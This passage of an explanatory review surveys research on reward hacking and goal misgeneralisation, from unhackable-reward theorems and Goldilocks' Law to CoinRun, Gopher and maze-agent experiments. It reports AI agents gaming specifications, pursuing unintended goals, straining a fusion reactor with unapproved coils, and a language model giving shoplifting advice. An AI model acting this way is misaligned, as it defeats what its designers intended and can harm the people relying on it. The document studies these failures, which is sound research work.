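This works only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random, and its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. A policy that always cleans just the attic earns a reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and has a 90% chance of cleaning the bedroom earns 0.9 on average. The reward therefore favours the first policy, even though the owner gets 1 clean room from it and an average of 1.9 from the second.

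Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. They considered environments with finitely many situations and actions, in which an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities. In these environments, if U and V are an unhackable pair and neither gives every policy the same score, U must rank all policies exactly as V does.

The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum. For each action in each situation, the sum includes the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there (counting later steps for less, if the reward does). We can therefore picture a reward as a direction in the space of these frequencies, with higher scores further along it. If U and V point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the score on U and lowers it on V, and such a step is always available when probabilities can vary smoothly.

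With a finite set of policies, that small step may not be available. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such set with at least two policies that behave differently, and for any V, there is a U that is unhackable, is not constant, and ranks some policies differently from V. The set could contain every policy that never acts at random. But considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on U, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because probabilities can still vary smoothly within those sets.

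A designer can know that a safe simplification exists without knowing what it is. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2. An equal reward for each room is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't act at random. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the owner would rather have a clean kitchen than the other two rooms together. The designer needs to know V quite well to tell these cases apart.

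Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, because it counts any disagreement between U and V, even a small or harmless one. For example, a policy that solves climate change would score badly on a reward for washing dishes, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find that policy. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

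A narrower guarantee, covering only two policies, can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares a trusted reference policy with the policy that scores highest on a repaired reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable for that pair. So if the second policy scores higher than the reference on the repaired reward, it doesn't score lower than the reference on the true reward.

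Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how long a safe objective would have to be. They consider a fixed U that scores outcomes and an agent capable enough to find the policy that maximises it. Their lower bound on the information about V that U must contain is roughly

bits in U ≥ (1/p) × (bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome)

where p is the highest chance that any particular outcome turns out to be achievable. The designer doesn't know in advance what will be possible, so it isn't enough to identify one good outcome. The objective also has to cover the alternatives in case that one is out of reach, and it takes about 1/p of them.

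The result depends heavily on the values of p and the second factor. If p is one in a billion and the second factor is 9 bits, the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte. That is far too much to write by hand, but people do collect datasets of that size. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the terabyte estimate is for writing out one outcome in full. The theorem only requires enough information to pick out *some* acceptable outcome, which could be far less if many outcomes are acceptable.

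Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one power cut will dislike the next. In a second version, the agent can generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. They accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, but are concerned that there are too many possible failures to identify in advance.

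### What people do about incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI objectives to contracts, which suggests that designers shouldn't expect to specify everything they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that contracts and AI objectives stay incomplete for similar reasons. In AI, designers make mistakes, some values are hard to measure, and engineering is costly.

Courts, custom and renegotiation fill the gaps in contracts, but nothing similar fills the gaps in an optimiser's fixed objective U. Its designers therefore need another way to limit the damage from what they left out.

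### Optimising less

One option is to stop before U reaches its maximum. In the first scratching example, any stopping point between 20 and 80 strokes leaves the patient better off than at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They replace simple maximisation with a compromise:

maximise λ × (expected score on U) − (distance from a default policy)

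A larger λ means stronger optimisation. They show that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about V is enough for some combination of U and λ to do better than any policy chosen without information. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training or stop training early.

The theorem doesn't determine how large λ should be, and a designer can't work this out from U, because U keeps rising after V has started to fall. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found make trial and error risky, since a designer may get little warning. Weaker optimisation also gives up some of the benefit of a capable system. And Arbital points out that an option that scores reasonably well on U can still be bad by V. For example, a robot could stop at 50 strokes but make every one painful.

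### Restricting the available actions

Another option is to remove dangerous actions altogether. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to control the hot plasma in a fusion reactor by adjusting magnetic coils. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to use them. The physicists asked the team not to run that controller again, so the team removed those coils from the agent's possible actions and retrained it successfully.

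This worked because the coils were few and easy to name, and because experts noticed the strain before anything broke. Arbital similarly recommends, more generally, approving a limited range of policies and searching within it, instead of searching as widely as possible and excluding known dangers. This removes even options nobody has thought of, but it also removes good ones, such as a safe way to use the extra coils.

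Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave every attribute missing from U as it found it. With a suitable U, anything that raises U must then raise V. But the scratching robot couldn't improve at all under this rule, because it already uses all its effort at the start and could add strokes only by taking effort away from comfort. It is also hard to build a robot that protects many things nobody has listed.

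### Revising the objective

A designer can also replace U as circumstances change, much as parties renegotiate a contract. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new objective or switch it off. If there is no limit to the damage the robot might do between checks, the person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

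They get a better result by assuming that the robot doesn't waste resources, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to gain more of one that U mentions. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning how much V would gain from a little more of an attribute, relative to how much of the shared limit that would use up. In the first scratching example, at 20 strokes, another unit of effort adds about 0.11 to V if it goes into strokes and 0.06 if it goes into comfort, so an objective that counts only strokes is good for now. At 50 strokes the two gains are equal, and the person should stop the robot or change the objective.

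An incomplete objective U can be safe for a while if somebody replaces it in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that revising the objective while banning changes to the omitted attributes can eventually lead to the best possible state. Each new objective covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, so the robot can move resources from one to the other.

These results hold only if the world changes slowly compared with how often the person checks it and the robot doesn't interfere with the revisions. The person must also recognise which attributes currently matter most. This would have been difficult with the scratching robot, because the force on the patient's arm was hard to see on video. Even a perfectly revised U may not be enough, since an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

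## How does goal misgeneralisation arise from an unnoticed alternative?

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The researchers wanted the agents to get the coin, so U and V were the same.

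The agents learned to play well. But when the researchers put the coin in a random place in each level, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, where the coin had always been during training.

| Possible goal | Training: coin beside the end wall | Test: coin somewhere else | Test: end wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Earns 10 | Earns 10 | Goes to the coin |
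| Go to the end wall | Earns 10 | Usually misses the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Earns 10 | Usually misses the coin | Runs through the wall |

All three goals earn full reward in training, so the reward does not favour any one of them. They can be told apart only in the test levels. All 114 times an agent reached a wall it could pass through, it kept running, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to find the wall.

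Someone who checked only the reward would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is in the choice of training levels. If the training environment counts as part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, this objective is under-specified even though its reward is correct.

A simple way to tell goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming is to calculate the agent's reward in the new situation. The boat that circled a lagoon was gaming its specification and scored more than human players did, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has misgeneralised and scores nothing.

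### How many varied levels does it take?

Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different terrain and obstacles. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and nearly 100 million levels to draw on, and their agents also ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible, the agents earned almost as much reward, so apparently they had only been getting misplaced coins by bumping into them.

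When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agents became much more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level could later find coins anywhere.

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other games. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. To their surprise, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three similar mazes. In two, agents pursued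 the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one, while in the third, 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved why a few such levels may not be enough. Scale the reward so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and call a level "telling" if pursuing the wrong goal there can cost the agent reward. Then use these letters:

- α is the share of telling levels in training.
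- β is the share of telling levels in deployment.
- C is an amount that pursuing the wrong goal costs, at least, in each telling level.
- ε is how far below the best possible score training may stop.

An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each telling level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, the agent scores well enough to pass training, but it can lose more than βC in deployment. Suppose 2% of training levels are telling and training may stop within 3% of the best score, so the agent passes. If 90% of deployment levels are telling and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss in deployment is over 0.72 out of 1.

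The theorem shows only that training *can* produce such an agent, and most of Langosco and colleagues' agents did better than this worst case. But the theorem explains why a designer who has included some levels that distinguish the intended goal from the alternative should still check that there are enough of them. If there are too few, an agent can ignore them and lose little reward.

### Other early experiments

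In CoinRun, the only connection between the coin and the end of the level was that they were always together. An agent can also learn to pursue something that is useful for earning the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys in a maze and use them to open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

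Shah and colleagues described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for correct visits and lost reward for wrong ones. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which always went to the wrong sphere next. The agent still followed it and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its recent reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour.

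Their experiment with Gopher, an early large language model, involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it ten examples of how to work out expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. In the examples, a computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

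The instruction above the examples specified what Gopher should do in this case. It described a computer that could deal with "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the answer once it knew all the values. But the examples also fitted the rule "always ask something first", and Gopher's behaviour matched that rule.

A new situation can also arise without anyone changing the environment. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where the trees could stop growing back altogether,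 it never recovered.

In a game with apples, monsters and protective shields, agents earned reward only for collecting apples. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields were worth collecting then. Agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting too many shields in 200-step games, even after the monsters had gone. Their training did contain evidence that shields weren't the goal, since they had sometimes earned reward for apples and never for shields. But in short games, a strong preference for shields had reduced their reward only slightly. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem.

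### What counts as goal misgeneralisation?

On Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent has misgeneralised its goal if it stays competent when its surroundings change but scores badly there, because it "appears to optimize a different reward". To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

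p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule for choosing actions that isn't directed at any goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the path. If the reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

The researchers tested the method on paths across a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The researchers had scripted these paths themselves, so the test shows only that the method can separate clear cases. They also say that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

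Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a case where, in a new situation, a system is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead. "Capable" means that the system could be made to do the task well with a better prompt, or with much less training than learning it from scratch would take. The definition doesn't require the system to have an internal representation of a goal.

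Shah and colleagues' definition covers systems such as Gopher, whereas Langosco and colleagues' applies only to reinforcement learning. The two definitions can also classify the same agent differently. Suppose the coin is on a high ledge that a CoinRun agent has never learned to reach, and the agent runs to the end of the level. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would be goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is competently doing something else and earning no reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would not be, because the agent couldn't have got the coin.

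*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a stricter definition of goal misgeneralisation, which is easier to use in proofs. The agent must act as well as possible by the training reward in every training situation. In the new situations, it must act as well as possible by some other goal and very badly by the training reward. Few real agents would meet it, since even a good CoinRun agent sometimes dies.

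The paper calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if they have the same best policies in every training situation. Suppose that pursuing one goal outside training can lead to bad results by the other, and that training may produce any agent that does as well as possible in training. The paper proves that training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict, from how an agent was trained, which goal it will pursue.

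### Wrong goal or lack of skill?

Agents also fail in new situations because they stop being able to do anything useful, which is a failure of capability. In their slides about CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails when the researchers change the contrast of the picture. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

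The difference matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. An agent that got stuck or moved randomly among the spheres would usually finish with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert kept losing points, which it could do only because it was good at getting around obstacles.

The two failures can be hard to separate. When the key-collecting agent chased pictures of keys, it seemed to have the wrong goal, but it also failed to distinguish a key in the maze from one on the display.

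### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Someone who watched a CoinRun agent play only training levels couldn't tell whether it was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have long known about this problem, which they call *unidentifiability* because the evidence fits several goals and so doesn't identify one.

Shah and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralisation with an assistant that learns how to book flights for a customer, Alice, from her past choices. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant has to find weights for these three features that reproduce her choices. The table shows the two trips the assistant learned from and an invented third trip.

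| Trip | Flight | Alice's score: −cost − 5 per stop − 3 if at night | Learned score: cost − 5 per stop + 2 if at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | Direct, night, cost 8 (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | One stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | One stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
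| New | Direct, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New | Direct, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the right flight on the first two trips. On the new trip, the learned weights pick an expensive night flight over a cheap daytime one. Alice's past choices can't rule out the learned weights because each trip had only one direct flight, and her dislike of stops was enough to explain why she took it. Seeing her choose between two direct flights could help the assistant rule them out, but repeating the same two trips wouldn't because it would add no new information.

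Often the ambiguity does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies which rewards a system cannot rule out even with unlimited data of various kinds, such as expert demonstrations or people's comparisons of two behaviours. Many rewards usually remain, but for most kinds of data the same policy is best under all of them, as long as the environment stays the same.

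An unnoticed alternative causes trouble when the environment changes. Suppose a robot crosses an icy bridge and falls half the time. A reward of 10 for crossing and 0 for falling averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for crossing and 10 for falling. Demonstrations on this bridge may fit both equally well. If someone then grits the bridge so that the robot falls only one time in ten, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, a learned reward that fits the old environment perfectly could assign any average value to an action whose possible results have become more or less likely. The result assumes that rewards can depend on what happens after an action, as they do on the bridge.

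The CoinRun agents received the correct reward directly, so their problem is similar to, but not the same as, inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that in both cases, the situations that would separate two goals appear only after learning has finished.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a harder version. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward R and a *planner* p, meaning whatever turns a reward into actions, well or badly:

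p(R) = π

If nothing is known about p, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin may be skilfully heading for the end. It may want the coin but be hopeless at getting it. Or it may want to avoid the end but always choose the worst action for that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the odder ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, in which the agent has the opposite goal and always does the opposite of what would help achieve it. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as a planner that ignores its reward and always does the same thing. Part of their argument is informal, because how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. Seeing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. Moving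 the coin distinguishes "get the coin" from "go to the end" only if we assume that the agent is reasonably good at achieving its goal.

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill, so both definitions of goal misgeneralisation rely on extra assumptions. Langosco and colleagues make assumptions about how likely various goals are and how an agent would pursue them. Shah and colleagues ask whether the system can quickly learn to do the intended task. If a little more training makes a CoinRun agent fetch coins from anywhere, it is natural to say that it could already run and jump but had a different goal. This seems a sensible assumption for a video game, but how much training counts as "a little" is a matter of judgement.

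### Had anyone thought of the alternative?

These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training lacks the situations that would rule it out. They are much weaker evidence that the situations were missing because nobody had thought of them, since in most of the experiments the researchers left them out on purpose.

| Case | What training lacked | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|
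| Cheese maze, keys and chests, monsters | Cheese away from the corner; plentiful keys; long games | Researchers left it out to demonstrate the failure |
| Gopher | Examples with no unknowns | Researchers left them out to demonstrate the failure |
| CoinRun | Coins away from the end | The standard game always puts the coin there, and researchers who saw the ambiguity made use of it |
| Following the anti-expert | Partners that go the wrong way | Unclear, but nobody designed the failure |
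| Skin cancer classifier | Enough variety in which photographs contain rulers | Probably an oversight |
| Code checker (hypothetical) | Faults that people can't detect | People can't label the examples correctly |

CoinRun is a partial exception. It belongs to a set of games whose makers varied the levels greatly so that agents would learn general skills, but in CoinRun they always put the coin on the same side of the level. They may not have noticed that an agent could therefore succeed by heading for that side rather than for the coin, or it may not have mattered for what they wanted to study. Langosco and colleagues clearly had noticed, since they moved the coin to test for this.

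The anti-expert is a better candidate for a real oversight. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), Shah, Krakovna and colleagues call it an example "that we didn't design". It came out of earlier work on how agents learn from one another. But somebody in that work thought of a misleading partner in time to test the agent with one. It isn't clear whether they had thought of it earlier and decided to leave it out of training.

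The skin cancer case, which Shah and colleagues take from earlier research, looks more like something nobody had foreseen. The developers of a system for classifying skin lesions noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. By contrast, in a similar and often repeated example, researchers deliberately produced a classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, by choosing only snowy pictures of wolves.

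Designers can also know about an alternative and be unable to exclude it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical system that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system might learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of reporting whether the code is correct. The two behaviours differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer can't supply the correct labels for that code that would rule out the alternative.

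Sometimes it is unclear whether the feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers. If so, the ratings were at fault, because the model learned what they rewarded.

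The best argument that imagination matters is that some conditions never vary in training, so designers have to imagine them changing. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. To prevent this, a designer would have had to think of a time when people avoid restaurants. Training also takes place without a major world war and in developed countries with cheap clean water, and few designers would list these among the conditions of their experiment. This resembles Arbital's point that people rely on everyday generalisations without noticing them.

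But the restaurant case is invented, and Shah and colleagues say that deliberately designed examples reveal little about how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice. They suggest measuring what share of the features that stay fixed in training cause this failure when someone changes them. Such a study would also need a list of the features, so it could miss the ones that nobody thinks to vary. (Some training methods search for telling situations automatically, which reduces the need to think of them in advance.)

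### Is "misgeneralisation" the right word?

Langosco and colleagues first called the problem "objective robustness failure", then adopted "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues. Nate Soares thinks the new name is misleading because it covers two different problems. An AI that seemed to be trying to make people happy during training might have been pursuing a single concept that is close to our concept of happiness but differs from it in extreme cases. Or it might have had only a mixture of goals that happened to combine to produce the same behaviour until conditions changed.

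Soares thinks the word suits the mixture of goals especially badly. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception. Soares thinks this happened because people never had reproductive fitness as a goal, not because they had the concept and extended it wrongly to new circumstances. Soares also worries that treating the two problems as one makes both easier to dismiss, because people may assume that a more intelligent AI would know what we mean by happiness. Soares replies, much as Bostrom did about smiles, that an AI could know this and still not pursue it.

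Some of those who replied defended the word. One argument is that it refers to the goal that best describes a system's behaviour, and makes no claim about the system's internals. Another is that "mis-" only means contrary to what the designers intended, as when a programmer says a program behaved incorrectly. A critic answered that the word still suggests there is one natural way to generalise, and proposed "malgeneralisation" instead, but admitted that people might think it meant something malicious.

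An experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports that critic. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training made shape a better guide than colour, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the researchers meant "line" rather than "yellow thing".

One of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiments objected to Soares's first case. The researcher argued that an AI rewarded for making people happy still does well by its training objective if it drugs them, so the objective was mis-specified. This depends on what reward the AI would have earned for drugging people, which is much less clear than the reward for reaching a coin when the reward came from people who never rated anything like it. The researcher admitted that applying a reward function beyond its training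 situations is questionable, but knew of no better definition.

Others doubted that Soares's two cases are distinct, since goals can be mixed to different degrees. But the experiments suggest that an agent needn't have one clear alternative goal. Each CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that helped train the first by estimating how much reward was still to come. Those estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin, but the part that chose actions made the agent run straight through the wall.

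## Which of several compatible goals does an agent learn?

In CoinRun, the reward did not favour moving right over getting the coin, yet the agents mostly learned to move right. Something else must have favoured moving right, such as the network's design, its initial settings or behaviour the agents had learned earlier. Researchers have since varied some of these factors.

### Changing only the random seed

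Langosco and colleagues' agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked this by repeating the experiment with simpler mazes, which cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Here the seed fixed the network's initial settings and the mazes it trained on.

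Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The explanation seems to be that the agents receive a picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids and an agent can learn to find it with either. An agent that relies on the red grid has trouble detecting a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these were the agents that chose the line. They then trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green one, and the agents split roughly evenly. How strongly an agent preferred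 green to red explained 56% of the variation in its choices between a yellow gem and a red line.

The apparent preference for colour or shape came largely from an arbitrary choice between two grids. A designer would be unlikely to list "find it in the red grid" as an alternative goal, because people don't see yellow as two signals.

Some outcomes were also very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A designer who trained 100 agents would probably not have seen one like it.

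Seeds can matter for language models too. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. The runs produced very different personas, including a blissful one and a Party loyalist. But in this toy project the model's ratings of its own answers were the reward, so the reward differed between runs. This makes them weaker evidence about which goal a model learns when several fit a single fixed reward.

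### What an agent learned earlier

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agents.

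The agents' preferences were mostly coherent, even though training had given them no reason to choose, say, a blue cross over a green ring. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, much as the Elo system rates chess players. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

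Shape usually mattered more than colour, though this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of network they used, so it may not hold for other systems.

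Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first could interfere with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

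### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from nothing but the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million. It works as follows:

1. Give each object a value, v = φ · Sw. Here φ marks the object's colour and shape, w holds the ten numbers, and S is a table that controls how quickly agents learn about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
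2. Turn values into choices. The chance of reaching object a, rather than object b or neither, is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1).
3. Simulate training by changing w in small steps that raise p + τh(p), where p is the chance of reaching the goal. The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it keeps p from rising all the way to 1. If there is a second goal, start from the w that the first one produced.
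4. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to improve the fit. This involves 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent.

If the goal is the only object in the maze, simulated training settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. Training adds only the difference between 1/τ and the value the goal already has. This explains blocking, because an agent that likes red things already places some value on a red cross and so has less to learn about crosses.

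The table shows results calculated from the fitted S and τ for two training histories. For simplicity, every value starts at zero and each stage runs until the values settle.

| Training | Value of red cross | Value of blue cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.43 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Both agents value the red cross equally, so a designer who tested them only on their latest task couldn't tell them apart. But given a blue cross and a red ring, the first agent would tend to choose the cross and the second the ring.

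The method correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of cases, again leaving out near-ties, but Brown and Young had fitted it to those same agents. Its results on training histories they held back are better evidence. On their measure of error, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.368, the method scored 0.151 on the agents used for fitting and 0.153 on the held-back histories. A version fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the preferences of agents with two goals much better than guessing did.

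A version that ignored every goal but the last did worse, with an error of 0.204. But one that included all the goals and ignored their order had an error of 0.153 on the full data, almost as low as the complete method's. Apparently the goals an agent has trained on matter much more than their order, although order can make a large difference in particular cases, such as the one in the table.

All the agents used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network, in simple mazes. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed. The seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results that some of the individual preferences here may be due to chance. This should partly average out over so many similar histories.

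### Choosing among behaviours a model already has

The maze agents started with random settings, but a language model has usually learned many behaviours from text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly change how often the model uses each one.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme example by teaching a small language model to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answers correctly if the question has the label A and refuses if it has the label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

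The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers whichever name the model gave. It began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to 0 because Alice refuses questions with that label, even though the questions were otherwise identical. The original model had scored 0.65, so training had selected Alice without making the model better at the questions than it originally was.

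(A move from Alice half the time to Alice all the time should roughly double the accuracy. Barzdukas and colleagues explain that they had measured accuracy using the model's single most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers at random in a preliminary run, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

They support this with a proposition about an idealised model, which is a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Write w_i for the weight of policy i, r_i for its average reward in training, and R for the average reward of the whole mixture. Training then pushes the logarithm of each weight up or down by

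w_i × (r_i − R)

before rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. Two results follow. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually lose all their weight. And if several policies tie for best, one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead over one that starts with less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CoinRun agent starts with a weight of 0.4 on moving right, 0.2 on getting the coin and 0.4 on wandering. The first two policies earn a reward of 1 and wandering earns 0, so the average reward R is 0.6. The push is 0.16 for moving right, 0.08 for getting the coin and −0.24 for wandering. Moving right and getting the coin earn the same reward, so moving right gets the larger push only because it started with more weight.

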